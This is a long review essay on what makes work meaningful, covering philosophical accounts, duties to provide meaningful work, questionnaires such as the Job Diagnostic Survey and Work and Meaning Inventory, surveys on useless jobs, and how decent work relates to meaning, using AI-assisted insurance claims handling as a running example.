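Althorpe takes one example from the anthropologist David Graeber, who collected accounts of pointless jobs. In it, office workers make mind maps that nobody will ever see. One of these workers might like his job and sincerely call it meaningful.

On a subjective account, a pointless job is meaningful if the worker finds it so. Althorpe considers this absurd and compares such jobs to the punishment of Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must forever roll a boulder up a mountain, only for it to roll back down each time. A defender of the subjective account might reply that nobody could really find such work meaningful. Althorpe answers that people do, for reasons that have little to do with the work. Managers may encourage the feeling because it raises productivity. Workers may compare their jobs with worse ones or with unemployment, or tell themselves the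 work is important so that they can get through the day.

This is the problem of *adaptive preferences*. People often adjust what they want to what they can get, so their contentment is poor evidence that their situation is good. It doesn't follow that the worker is wrong to be content, and his lack of alternatives isn't reason enough to dismiss his opinion, since he might say the same if he had many. But if circumstances can produce the feeling whether or not the work has any point, the feeling cannot be enough to make the work meaningful.

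The subjectivist can also accept the conclusion. The philosopher John Rawls imagined someone whose great pleasure is counting blades of grass, and Tyssedal reads him as conceding that this might really be the good for that person. The problem with this concession is clearest in Mortimer's thought experiment, in which a job consists of purposeless drudgery but comes with a pill that makes it feel extremely meaningful. Someone looking for meaningful work could reasonably turn that job down, even knowing that no other job would feel as meaningful.

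A more modest defence, which Mortimer largely accepts, is that psychologists have good reason to study workers' experience of meaning because it helps to predict their behaviour and well-being. This justifies measuring the experience, but it doesn't show that meaningful work consists only of that experience.

The mind maps are also a problem for autonomy accounts. If making them takes skill and the worker decides how to do it, his work seems to count as meaningful. A defender can reply that an activity that contributes nothing to anyone is not work, and so cannot be meaningful work. Althorpe objects that contribution then plays no part in making work meaningful. A mechanic who repairs a customer's car and a hobbyist who tinkers with old engines would find meaning in the same thing, the complexity of the task, even though the mechanic is doing it for somebody else.

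The job is meaningless on Tyssedal's account because there is no good reason to make the maps. One could object that this only replaces the question of what makes work meaningful with the question of what counts as a good reason. Tyssedal accepts this, and points out that people do argue about whether work is meaningful by arguing about whether there are reasons to do it.

### The discarded drafts

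An insurer employs a writer to draft letters telling customers why it accepted or refused their claims. She chooses how to explain each decision, and her manager often praises the results. Without telling her, the firm deletes every draft and sends customers letters written by an AI system instead. The AI's letters are clear and accurate, and the writer's pay stays the same.

The case is invented. It differs from the mind-map case because the writer is mistaken about what happens to her work, and because customers do get the help she means to give them.

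| Account | Contented maker of mind maps | Writer of discarded drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Meaningful | Meaningful for as long as she feels it is |
| Objective: autonomy | Meaningful if the maps take skill and he decides how to make them | Apparently meaningful, since she uses skill and discretion |
| Objective: good reasons | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| Hybrid | Meaningless, though he cares about the maps | Meaningless, unless a good letter has value without a reader |

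If the writer found out, she would probably say that her work had been pointless for months, not that it had become pointless that morning. Mortimer makes a similar argument about zookeepers, who in one study said their work was meaningful because it contributed to conservation. If they learned that they had been hindering conservation, they would surely agree that they had been wrong about what their work meant, but on a subjective account they could not have been wrong.

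A subjectivist could respond by changing the test, so that work is meaningful if the worker would find it meaningful *knowing the facts*. That gives a plausible answer about the writer, but whether her work is meaningful now depends partly on facts about the letters, which brings the account close to a hybrid. The new test also doesn't help with the maker of mind maps, who may already know that nobody looks at them.

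Defenders of autonomy can argue that the table is too generous to the firm. They can say that the writer is trying to help customers and the firm has hidden the one fact she needs to do that, so her freedom to choose her words gives her little autonomy. This is a good answer to the deception, but it would not apply if the firm told her the truth and she kept writing for the money, with as much skill and discretion as before.

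Tyssedal illustrates the good-reasons account with a real job very similar to the letter writer's. One of Graeber's informants organised leisure activities in a care home, but spent most of her time interviewing residents about their preferences and filling in forms that nobody used. Giving residents activities they enjoy is worthwhile, but it was no reason to fill in forms she would throw away. Likewise, customers' need for clear letters is no reason to write drafts the firm will delete. The writer's salary gives her a reason to keep the job, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to want the drafts.

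On a hybrid account, the writer has a real attachment to something that is missing. The letter's purpose is to tell a customer why the insurer will not pay for her roof, so it seems weak to argue that a well-made letter is worth writing even if nobody reads it, as a poem might be.

If the firm instead kept the drafts and used them to check the AI's letters for errors, there would be a good reason to write them and customers would benefit, so the work would be meaningful on Tyssedal's account. Mortimer's answer would depend on what the writer values. He describes Anne, who works for a charity that sends food and medicine to a poor country, and learns that another group has been diverting the aid to a neighbouring country whose people are at least as needy. Her work may still have been meaningful if she cares about helping poor people in general, but if she cares about the country she meant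 to help, she may feel that it never was, even though it did just as much good. By the same reasoning, the writer's work keeps its meaning if she values customers getting accurate letters, but loses it if she values explaining things to them herself.

People often care about being the one who achieves something. Mortimer mentions the dispute between Newton and Leibniz over who discovered calculus, and argues that such people want the achievement to be theirs, as well as the credit. Philosophers who write about an "achievement gap" argue that AI threatens this kind of achievement more generally.

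### Whether employers or states owe people meaningful work

Some philosophers think that people have a claim to meaningful work as well as to decent work. One common argument starts from autonomy:

1. Most adults have to work for a living, and work takes up a large part of their lives.
2. Work that never calls for skill or judgement weakens a person's capacity to direct her own life.
3. A just society must protect that capacity in all its members.
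4. Most workers cannot secure meaningful work for themselves, because employers decide how to divide up the tasks and few workers can afford to hold out for a better job.
5. The state must therefore make sure that meaningful work is available, by regulating how employers organise work or by providing jobs itself.

The first premise is in little doubt, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts full-time work at between 1,500 and 2,500 hours a year. The second reflects Adam Smith's old worry that endlessly repeating a few simple operations would leave workers stupid and ignorant. But the second premise is an empirical claim, and sceptics about work reply that people can also develop their abilities through volunteering, family life or play. If they can, shorter hours might protect autonomy just as well as better jobs would.

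The encyclopedia attributes to Rawls another version of the argument, based on self-respect instead of autonomy. People need to believe that their plans are worth pursuing and that they can carry them out, and lacking the opportunity for meaningful work undermines these beliefs. A just state may therefore have to act as employer of last resort.

Bankins and Formosa (2023) argue in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work* that organisations have strong reasons to offer meaningful work, because it respects workers' autonomy, helps them flourish and improves their well-being. Other considerations, such as efficiency, can outweigh these reasons, and some workers may prefer more money or leisure. An insurer that made its claims handlers' work less meaningful by introducing AI would not necessarily be acting wrongly, but it would have to take that loss into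 account.

Bowie (1998) lists six features of meaningful work, one of which is a wage sufficient for physical welfare. An employer who pays less than this already fails the standard of decent work, so the wage requirement does not depend on any theory of meaning.

Mortimer denies that employers or governments have a duty to provide meaningful work, since they cannot make a worker's commitments for her. He does think they have a duty not to make it difficult for her to form or pursue those commitments. He regards his disagreement with people who think meaningful work is owed as largely verbal, because he allows that employers and governments may owe people "good work", with features such as autonomy and adequate pay.

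The argument makes little sense on a subjective account, because if meaning were only a feeling, an employer could meet its obligations by changing how the job feels. Althorpe describes Amazon warehouses where pickers repeat the same few movements all shift beneath giant messages telling them to have fun and make history. Anyone who thinks such messages could not fulfil a duty to provide meaningful work has to say which features the work itself must have, and liberals object to that step.

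### The liberal objection

Arneson (1987) defined meaningful work as interesting work that calls for intelligence and initiative, in a job that gives people considerable freedom and a democratic say in the enterprise. As Arneson (2009) recalls in *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited*, he concluded that in an efficient economy where workers ran their firms democratically and shared benefits and burdens fairly, the state would have no moral reason to intervene so that more people had meaningful work.

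A passage from the 2009 article, excerpted on For Work / Against Work's page *Market Socialism*, sets out the objection. People reasonably want many things from their economic activity besides meaningful work, and a state that promotes this one good unfairly favours those who want it. One claims handler may want difficult cases, while another wants a simple job that pays well and ends at four. If the state taxes both to subsidise more challenging jobs, the second pays for the first one's idea of a good life. Liberals who think the state should be neutral between such ideas consider this unjust.

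A supporter of the objection could add that people who want meaningful work can accept lower pay to get it. Mortimer cites a study in which American workers would, on average, give up as much as 23% of their future lifetime earnings for work that was always meaningful. But a worker who can barely pay her rent cannot afford a pay cut.

Another reply is that the handler's wish for a simple job may be an adaptive preference, formed because she stopped hoping for anything better. Respecting it would then mean respecting the effects of her limited options. This is a reason to give her better options, but it does not justify deciding for her, since even then she may choose to leave at four.

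Defenders of the self-respect argument respond to the demand for neutrality by arguing that people need self-respect whatever they want from life, so a state that protects it is not taking sides. Althorpe, in *Meaningful work, nonperfectionism, and reciprocity*, accepts that liberal defenders of meaningful work have to answer the charge of favouritism, but finds the existing defences, which rely on how work shapes people, too limited in their appeal.

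In 2009, Arneson argued against the answer he had given in 1987. He found it plausible that a good life includes meaningful work, and that what people fundamentally owe one another is a fair distribution of good lives. If so, fairness to those who are worse off might require the state to intervene. The state might also have to intervene on paternalist or perfectionist grounds. Perfectionism holds that the state may promote what is truly good for people even where they disagree about it. Keat (2009), in *Reply to Arneson*, agreed that a case for promoting meaningful work could justify state action, but rejected much of the 2009 argument and defended part of the 1987 article against Arneson's later criticism.

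The objection is most convincing against a policy that pushes everyone towards one kind of job. It is weaker against policies that widen people's choices, such as requiring employers to consult staff before automating the parts of their work they value. Minimum conditions like those the ILO promotes are easier to defend to people with different ideas of a good life, because almost everyone needs safety and enough to live on.

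### What a survey of feelings can miss

Suppose a researcher asks the insurer's writer to rate how meaningful her work is from 1 to 7, once before the firm starts deleting her drafts and once afterwards. She answers 6 both times. On a subjective account, her answers are correct and her work is as meaningful as before. On a good-reasons or hybrid account, she has lost what made her work meaningful, and the researcher couldn't detect this with a better question or a larger sample, because she doesn't know that the firm deletes her drafts.

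To detect the loss, the researcher would have to find out what the firm does with the drafts. The evidence needed depends on the account of meaningful work. An autonomy account requires evidence of which decisions the writer still makes, while Tyssedal's account requires evidence of whether anyone has a use for what she writes. A hybrid account requires the writer's own answer as well, and Mortimer's version also requires asking her what she values about the work.

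Few employers are likely to deceive their staff this thoroughly, but workers may be unaware of smaller things. A claims handler who corrects AI drafts may not know whether a later step in the software overwrites her corrections before they reach the customer. If it does, she may continue to report that they matter. Conversely, a depressed handler may rate her work as meaningless even though her corrections regularly save customers from wrongful refusals. On Tyssedal's account, her work is still meaningful, so her low rating would be misleading.

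## How the meaningfulness of work is measured

Researchers mostly measure how meaningful work is by asking workers what their jobs require and how they feel about doing them. Some questionnaires ask mainly about the job and others about the worker's experience, while large workforce surveys often have room for only one or two questions on the subject. The choice of questions matters because the same change to a job can raise one score and lower another.

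### The job characteristics model

In the early 1970s, many American companies were "enriching" dull jobs to make them more motivating. In *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, Hackman and Oldham (1974) worried that job enrichment was becoming a fad, partly because researchers had no good way to measure what it changed. They wrote a questionnaire to examine a job before an employer redesigns it and to check the results afterwards. They published the questionnaire in a journal in 1975 and a test of the theory behind it, the job characteristics model, in 1976.

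The model has five job features:

- *Skill variety* is how many different activities and skills the job requires.
- *Task identity* is how far the worker completes a whole, recognisable piece of work.
- *Task significance* is how much the job affects other people's lives or work.
- *Autonomy* is how much freedom the worker has to schedule the work and decide how to do it.
- *Feedback* is how clearly the work itself shows her whether she is doing it well.

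According to the model, skill variety, task identity and task significance make work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes workers feel responsible for the results, and feedback tells them what the results are. Hackman and Oldham thought that a job motivates people only if they feel all of this at once, so they averaged the features that produce meaning and multiplied the average by autonomy and feedback:

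motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Workers rate each feature from 1 to 7, so scores can run from 1 to 343. Scores averaged about 125 among 658 employees in seven American businesses. An engineering maintenance job scored 260, and a job processing cheques in the back room of a bank scored 30.

A job rated 7 on everything except autonomy, which is rated 1, scores only 49 because autonomy is a multiplier. If task identity is rated 1 instead, the job scores 245, because high variety and significance partly make up for it.

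Each rating is the average of three answers. One item on task identity asks whether the job is a complete piece of work or only a small part of one that other people or "automatic machines" finish. According to *Job Diagnostic Survey (JDS)*, most researchers use only the 15 items on the five features. The full questionnaire also has four items on experienced meaningfulness. Two ask about the respondent's own feelings, such as whether most of what she does seems "useless or trivial", and two ask how her colleagues feel about the same job.

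### A higher score for a smaller task

Suppose a team of claims handlers fills in the survey before and after their employer introduces the AI drafting system. The figures are invented team averages.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 5 | 4 |
| Task identity | 6 | 3 |
| Task significance | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 4 |
| Feedback | 4 | 7 |
| **Motivating potential** | **113** | **121** |

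Before: (5 + 6 + 6) / 3 × 5 × 4 = 113

After: (4 + 3 + 6) / 3 × 4 × 7 = 121

The handlers used to take each claim from the first reading to the final letter. Now they only check drafts, so their task identity score has halved, and they use fewer skills and have less say in how they work. But the system shows them whether each customer accepted the decision or appealed, which raises their feedback score from 4 to 7.

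The total rises by 7% because of feedback, which does not contribute to meaningfulness in the model. The average of variety, identity and significance, the part of the formula that does, falls from 5.7 to 4.3. Hackman and Oldham's procedure for diagnosing a job might fail to detect this fall, because it examines the separate features only if the total is low. If the handlers had rated feedback 6 instead of 7, the total would have fallen to 104 instead of rising.

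Oldham, Hackman and Pearce report that motivating potential is positively related to workers' satisfaction and motivation, but this doesn't show that multiplying the ratings is better than adding them. In a 1987 meta-analysis, Fried and Ferris found that adding the five ratings predicted such outcomes at least as well. For the claims handlers, adding gives the opposite result, because the sum of their ratings falls from 26 to 24.

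Later evidence also leaves it uncertain which features of a job produce meaning. QIC-WD's *Meaningful Work*, a research summary for organisations that employ child welfare staff, cites a 2007 meta-analysis in which autonomy, feedback from the job, skill variety and task significance were strongly related to experiencing meaning at work, while task identity was only moderately related. If these relationships are causal, better feedback could make up for some of the meaning that the handlers lose by no longer writing the letters. They may not be causal, because people who like their jobs may rate everything about them highly.

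Hackman and Oldham wanted the five ratings to describe the job itself, regardless of how the worker felt about it. To check this, they asked supervisors to rate the same jobs, and the researchers rated each job after watching it for an hour or two. Employees' ratings of autonomy agreed fairly well with the researchers' (a correlation of 0.76), but their ratings of task identity had a correlation of only 0.32 with the researchers' and 0.31 with the supervisors'. Supervisors also rated the jobs as more significant than employees did, while the researchers rated them as less significant. The average motivating potential score was 134 from supervisors' ratings, 121 from employees' and 100 from the researchers'. The claims handlers' gain of eight points is small compared with these differences.

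Task identity also had the lowest reliability of the five features, at 0.59. Hackman and Oldham therefore advised against using the survey to diagnose one person's job. They estimated that averaging the scores of five or more people doing the same job would give a reliability above 0.85 on every scale.

The survey combines objective and subjective ideas about meaning. The job features it measures, especially autonomy and the use of skill, resemble those in the philosophers' objective accounts. But Hackman and Oldham use "experienced meaningfulness" for a state of mind that these features produce, which is closer to a subjective account. They also expected some people to respond to these features more strongly than others, so a separate section measures how much a worker wants personal growth. For instance, it asks whether she would prefer a job with important decisions or one with pleasant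 colleagues. A handler who wants a simple job that ends at four might not welcome a higher motivating potential.

### The Work and Meaning Inventory

Steger, Dik and Duffy (2012), in *Measuring Meaningful Work*, set out to measure the experience of meaning directly. Their Work and Meaning Inventory, which QIC-WD calls the most common measure of meaningful work, has ten items in three subscales:

| Subscale | Items | Example |
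|---|---|---|
| Positive meaning | 4 | I have discovered work that has a satisfying purpose |
| Meaning-making through work | 3 | My work helps me better understand myself |
| Greater good motivations | 3 | I know my work makes a positive difference in the world |

Researchers usually combine the subscales into a single score, which depends on the version they use. The Turkish adaptation described in *Work and Meaning Inventory* offers five answers for each item, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An English copy, *Work as Meaning Inventory* (Steger, Dik and Duffy, 2012), offers seven. Someone who always chooses the middle answer scores 30 on the first and 40 on the second.

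The inventory relies on a subjective account of meaningful work. Even its item about making a positive difference measures only whether the worker believes she makes one. The writer whose drafts the insurer deletes could sincerely give that item the top mark. The combined score is also a problem on a hybrid account, because high answers about self-understanding could hide a worker's belief that her work does nobody any good.

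*Sweeping the Floor or Putting a Man on the Moon* (2017), a review of scales for meaningful work, reports mixed results on validity. The inventory's subscales are reliable enough, with Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.72. Their correlations with a scale for calling range from 0.42 to 0.54, below the review's threshold of 0.70 for measures of similar concepts. This test is harsh, though, because a calling is narrower than meaningful work, and a much higher correlation would suggest that the inventory had measured calling instead. The statistical model's poor fit is more worrying, with a root mean square error of approximation of 0.09, above the review's limit of 0.06.

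Researchers who translated the inventory have not agreed on its structure either. *한국 일의 의미 척도(K-WAMI)의 타당화 연구* (최 and 이, 2017) confirmed the three subscales in a survey of 622 workers in South Korea and found the same structure for men and women. For the Polish version, *Work Meaning in Self and World Perspective*, by Puchalska-Kamińska, Czerw and Roczniewska, proposed two dimensions instead: what work means for oneself and what it means for others. This division may suit research on AI quite well, since a drafting system could help customers while leaving the handler with less to learn.

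The inventory may also be slow to reflect a change in someone's tasks. One item is "I have found a meaningful career", and a handler who has had twenty good years in the job may still agree with it a month after the drafting system arrives. Blustein and colleagues explain that researchers used to regard meaningfulness as a stable attitude to a job, but more recent studies show that it comes and goes. A handler might find her work meaningful on the day she gets a family's kitchen paid for and pointless the next day. A questionnaire that asks for an overall verdict cannot show whether AI has made the meaningful days less frequent or only less meaningful.

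### The Comprehensive Meaningful Work Scale

Lips-Wiersma and Wright published another questionnaire in 2012, based on two in-depth qualitative studies. The Map of Meaning's *Measuring the Meaning of Meaningful Work* describes the four sources of meaning it covers: developing the inner self, unity with others, serving others and expressing one's full potential. The questionnaire also covers the tensions between them, such as between one's own needs and other people's. A handler who spends every evening on the phone to distressed customers might score highly on serving others but poorly on balancing customers' needs with their own. Two further parts cover inspiration and staying realistic about the work.

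Like the Work and Meaning Inventory, the scale records how work seems to the worker, but it gives more detail about where meaning comes from. If a handler's score dropped after the drafting system arrived, her scores on the separate parts could show whether she missed her colleagues or the chance to use her abilities. Some items, such as "what we do is worthwhile", are about a group rather than the respondent. She could agree with that item because the company still pays people's claims, even if she thought her own checking was a formality.

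The scale's model fit meets the review's criteria, and *다차원적 일 의미감 척도(CMWS) 타당화 연구* (박, 설 and colleagues, 2022) found the same seven parts among 516 full-time employees in South Korea. However, *Sweeping the Floor or Putting a Man on the Moon* reports that the scale correlates at 0.71 with a measure of work engagement and at 0.69 with another measure of the meaning of work. A valid scale should correlate more with measures of its own concept than with measures of a different one, so this scale may not reliably distinguish people who are merely absorbed in their work from people whose work matters to them. It does distinguish meaning in work from meaning in life, with a correlation of only 0.19.

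The review recommends the inventory for studying the causes and effects of experienced meaning and the Comprehensive Meaningful Work Scale for studying how people, tasks and employers create that meaning, and no single total score suits both purposes well.

### One or two questions in a large survey

Surveys that ask tens of thousands of people about pay, hours, safety and health rarely have room for a 28-item questionnaire on meaning. The European Working Conditions Survey asks how often respondents have "the feeling of doing useful work", from always to never. The International Social Survey Programme asks whether they agree that "My job is useful to society".

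Such questions let researchers compare countries, occupations and years using representative samples, which the longer questionnaires seldom have. But researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha from a single item, and they have no subscales to explain why an answer changed. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, acknowledge that they had no data to test the reliability or validity of the European item. They rely on its face validity, meaning that it appears to measure the right thing, and on the trial interviews that survey staff use to find ambiguous questions.

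Usefulness is also narrower than meaning. A handler may know that her checks prevent mistakes and still find the work meaningless, or think it useful only to the insurer's shareholders. Items that use the word "meaningful" have a different problem. According to the review, people may agree with "the work that I do is meaningful to me" because the work is important to them.

All of these questions are about a job or career as a whole. Other researchers have asked workers to rate individual tasks instead, as Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work*.

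### Testing the claim that many jobs are useless

The anthropologist Graeber collected accounts of pointless jobs and used surveys to argue that such jobs are common. He defined a "bullshit job" as paid work so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it, though they have to pretend otherwise. He distinguished these from jobs that are useful but badly paid, such as cleaning. He held that workers are the best judges of whether their jobs have any social value, so his account treats uselessness as an objective feature of a job but relies on workers' subjective judgments as evidence.

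David Graeber's main evidence was a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world, and a Dutch poll that found a similar 40%. He then supposed that 37% of the remaining jobs exist only to support the useless ones, for example by cleaning the offices where people do them. This would add 23 points and bring the total to 60%. Soffia and colleagues object that this step no longer relies on workers' own judgment, because the people in those supporting jobs did not call their own jobs useless.

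Dur and van Lent tested the claim in *Socially Useless Jobs* with data from the International Social Survey Programme. In 2015, about 8% of more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries disagreed that their job was useful to society, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed, and about 75% agreed. The survey also asked whether having a useful job was important to them, and 77% said it was. Among people who cared about having a useful job, those without one were less satisfied with their jobs by about half a point on a seven-point scale, after allowing for pay, security and other conditions. Among people who did not care, the difference was about half as large. The second question therefore measures whether a worker cares about the value she says is missing, which a hybrid account needs to establish.

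Dur and van Lent (2019) explain in *Corrigendum* that their figures for earlier years contained an error: for 1989 and 2005, they had counted people who did not answer as agreeing that their jobs were useful. The corrected shares are 12% in 1989, 10% in both 1997 and 2005, and 8% in 2015. They still see no clear trend, and certainly not the rapid growth that Graeber described.

Soffia and colleagues found even fewer useless jobs in the European Working Conditions Survey. They counted a job as useless if the employee reported rarely or never having the feeling of doing useful work. In the 28 countries then in the EU, the share of such jobs fell from about 7% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015.

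Only 1.9% of business and administration professionals described their work as useless, compared with 8.1% of cleaners and 9.7% of refuse and other elementary workers. The highest share, 15.2%, was among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Graeber had expected useless jobs to be common in law, finance and administration and rare among cleaners and refuse collectors. Young British graduates were half as likely as other young British workers to call their jobs useless, although Graeber had argued that student debt pushes graduates into pointless jobs.

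One of his predictions did hold. British workers who felt useless at work averaged 49 on a well-being index, compared with 65 for the rest. The survey cannot show whether feeling useless lowered their well-being, since depression may also make people underrate what they do.

Soffia and colleagues suggest that bad management and too few chances to use one's abilities can make useful work feel useless. If so, workers' answers about whether their work is useful partly measure how their employers treat them. A labourer whose foreman ignores him may say his work is useless, although the building could not go up without it.

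*‘Bullshit’ After All* (Walo, 2023) tried to separate the effect of working conditions from that of the occupation itself. Among American workers whose jobs were equally routine and who had similar autonomy and quality of management, people in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to find their jobs socially useless, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. This gives Graeber some support without contradicting the European results. Manual workers may find their jobs useless more often because their conditions are worse, while some office workers may do so for reasons that better conditions would not remove.

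### How much depends on the wording

In Walo's data, from 2015, 19% of respondents gave negative answers, about four times the share in Europe that year. The American questions asked about a "positive impact on community and society" as well as useful work. Differences between the countries could explain part of the gap, but they cannot explain why surveys of British workers disagree:

| Survey, 2015 | What it asked about | Answers counted as useless | Share |
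|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey (UK and Ireland) | Feeling of doing useful work | Rarely or never | 5.6% |
| International Social Survey Programme (UK) | Job is useful to society | Disagree | 10% |
| YouGov (UK) | Job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | No | 37% |

The answer options probably explain some of the difference. The European survey counts people who feel useful "sometimes" as having useful jobs. In the international survey, people with doubts can choose the middle answer, and counting all their jobs as useless would raise the overall share of workers with useless jobs from 8% to 25%. The European interviewers also visited people at home, where some may have been reluctant to tell a stranger that their work was useless.

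But the questions also set very different standards. Soffia and colleagues agree with critics who call the YouGov question loaded, because a job can be useful to customers or neighbours without contributing to "the world". They argue that their own item matches Graeber's standard, since a job only has to provide something people want. But their item doesn't say whom the work should be useful to, and Graeber did not think benefiting an employer was enough. The European figure may therefore understate how much work is socially useless, while YouGov's overstates it.

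Comparisons between occupations or years are safer if everyone answers the same question, but the overall share of useless jobs means little unless the reader knows how the question was worded. Without contradicting herself, a claims handler could say that her work is always useful, neither agree nor disagree that it is useful to society, and deny that it makes a meaningful contribution to the world. Her job would then count as useful in the first survey, doubtful in the second and useless in the third.

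## Whether decency comes before meaning, and how to weigh the two

An AI drafting system might let the claims handler go home on time but leave her with duller work. If work has to be decent before people can find it meaningful, her employer should address her hours and pay first, even if it cares more about meaning. If a job can have either quality without the other, someone has to decide how much gain in one makes up for a loss in the other.

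### Psychology of working theory

In their 2016 psychology of working theory, Duffy, Blustein and two colleagues argue that people who have little money or face discrimination have less choice about their work, and so are less likely to get decent work. In their account, decent work helps people meet their needs for survival, contributing to society, and self-determination, which covers autonomy, a sense of competence, and a sense of connection to others. People who meet these needs at work then come to find their work meaningful.

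For the claims handler, survival means her salary pays the rent. She contributes by getting people's kitchens repaired, and she has self-determination if she decides how to handle a file and does it well. The theory predicts that if she is exhausted or afraid of losing her job, she will find it harder to meet these needs and the work will mean less to her.

Blustein and colleagues call decent work a threshold that most people must reach before they can experience meaningful work. One of their fictional examples is Kisha, an emergency nurse who feels called to help others. During the pandemic her hospital asks her to work 12-hour shifts with too few staff and little support. Her patients need her as much as ever, but she finds the job far less rewarding and is thinking of leaving nursing.

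Good evidence supports the first part of the theory. *Predictors of decent work within psychology of working theory* (2026), a meta-analysis of 38 studies, found that the strongest predictor of decent work was people's sense of choice in their careers. This sense of choice also helped explain why poverty and marginalisation are associated with less decent work.

It is harder to show that work usually has to be decent before people find it meaningful. Blustein and colleagues report correlations between decency and meaning of 0.40 to 0.53, so each accounts statistically for about 16% to 28% of the variation in the other. People with more decent jobs therefore tend to find them more meaningful. But if decency were a threshold, few people below it would find their work meaningful, and correlations of this size are possible even if many do.

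Some parts of decency predict meaning more often than others. Blustein and colleagues reviewed studies from eight countries that used the five subscales of the Decent Work Scale, and found that complementary values predicted meaning most often, followed by safety and access to healthcare. Complementary values are the part of the scale furthest from the ILO's standard, so this finding only weakly supports the idea that minimum conditions make work meaningful.

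### Which changes first

Russo, Zammitti and colleagues surveyed 276 Italian workers in the summer of 2023 for *Unlocking the power of meaningful work*. Their results fitted a model in which decent work makes work more meaningful, which in turn makes people more satisfied and engaged. But they surveyed the workers only once, so they could not see whether decency or meaning changed first. They also note that other researchers have treated engagement as a cause of meaning rather than a result.

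Allan, Autin and colleagues (2020), in *Decent and meaningful work*, surveyed a large online sample of working adults four times over nine months. Two of the researchers, Autin and Duffy, had helped to write the theory. People whose jobs were more decent overall also found them more meaningful overall. When a person's own job became more decent, it also tended to become more meaningful to them. The second result is more informative, because cheerful people who rate everything highly could partly explain the first.

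People in more decent work found it more meaningful partly because they felt they belonged to a community. When a person's own work became more decent, it also became more meaningful, partly because they helped others more. Allan and colleagues also tested social contact as an explanation but report no such role for it.

These findings fit the theory, but they do not show whether decency affects meaning or the reverse, because the two ratings rose together. Both ratings could also rise if workers who came to find their jobs more meaningful then judged their pay and hours more generously, or if a good new manager improved both decency and meaning. Researchers would need to check whether a change in decency comes before a change in meaning, and whether the reverse also happens.

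Martela, Gómez and colleagues (2021) tested whether the satisfaction of people's needs comes before or after they find their work meaningful, in *What makes work meaningful?* (Mortimer's philosophical account has the same main title). They surveyed Chilean workers three times, three months apart. Their model uses people's answers in one survey to predict their answers in the next, allowing for how meaningful they already found their work. Besides the three self-determination needs, they measured beneficence, the sense of doing good for other people.

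| Need | Effect on later meaning | Effect of meaning on the need later |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.25 | None found |
| Beneficence | 0.22 | None found |
| Competence | None found | 0.19 |
| Relatedness | None found | 0.12 |

The figure of 0.25 means that if two workers found their work equally meaningful at first, but one scored a standard deviation higher on autonomy, the model predicts that that worker will score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on meaning three months later. With all four needs in one model, autonomy and beneficence still predicted later meaning, but meaning no longer predicted any of the needs.

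The results support the theory for two needs, autonomy and doing good, but neither is among the ILO's ten elements of decent work, so meeting the ILO's minimum would not guarantee either. The sample is a poor test of whether people must earn enough to live on before they can find meaning in their work, because the workers were alumni of one university and generally earned more than the average Chilean. Only 148 of the original 631 answered all three surveys.

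Maunz and Glaser (2024), in *Longitudinal dynamics of psychological need satisfaction, meaning in work, and burnout*, surveyed German-speaking employees three times over a year and used a stricter model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within one person. As in earlier studies, people whose needs were better met also found more meaning in their work, but the researchers found only limited support for the idea that changes in how well a person's needs are met drive later changes in meaning. Burnout and loss of meaning each predicted the other, and burnout also predicted lower autonomy and competence later. A handler who burns out from her workload may start to feel that she has no say in her work, even though her employer has not changed the rules.

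### Herzberg's two factors

In the 1950s the psychologist Frederick Herzberg and two colleagues asked about 200 engineers and accountants in Pittsburgh to describe times when they had felt exceptionally good or bad about their jobs. The bad times mostly involved company policy, supervision and working conditions, which Herzberg grouped with pay as *hygiene factors*. The good times more often involved achievement, recognition and the work itself, which he called *motivators*.

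Herzberg concluded that good hygiene factors prevent dissatisfaction but do little to make people satisfied, which takes motivators. Hygiene factors resemble decency, and motivators resemble meaning. According to Herzberg's theory, if the claims handler's employer shortens her hours, she will have less to complain about, but her work will be no more meaningful. According to psychology of working theory, the shorter hours should also help make her work more meaningful. Allan and colleagues' results fit psychology of working theory better, though Herzberg was writing about satisfaction rather than meaning.

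Critics, including the psychologist Victor Vroom, objected that Herzberg's method could have produced his result. People tend to credit themselves for good times and blame the company for bad ones, so their stories would divide like this even if pay and achievement affected satisfaction in the same way.

In Herzberg's account, someone can be both satisfied and dissatisfied with the same job, because motivators can work even when hygiene factors are missing. Some people who feel called to badly paid work describe their jobs in much this way.

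### Meaningful work on poor terms

Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who felt called to the work found more meaning and significance in it. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty, to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard.

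In a news release from Brigham Young University, where he taught, Thompson describes a "significant, persistent negative relationship" between a sense of calling and salary. He suggested that managers might pay people with a strong calling less because they know these people won't quit. People with a strong calling may also accept low-paid jobs that others turn down.

A person can take a pay cut and still earn enough, so giving up some pay does not prove that a job falls below a minimum standard. But Blustein and colleagues use zookeepers as an example of meaningful work in exploitative conditions, with poor pay and little security. Their opposite example is a consultant in a safe, pleasant and secure job who sells clients models that she has reason to think won't help them.

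They suggest that people may be able to put meaning first only if they can meet their basic needs some other way, such as with money from their parents or health insurance through a spouse's job. Such help may not explain every case. They also cite a study of workers who clean abandoned flats in high-crime areas and take pride in the strength and stamina this dangerous work requires. The cleaners may be right to be proud, or their pride may be a way to make a bad job bearable, which would be another case of adaptive preferences.

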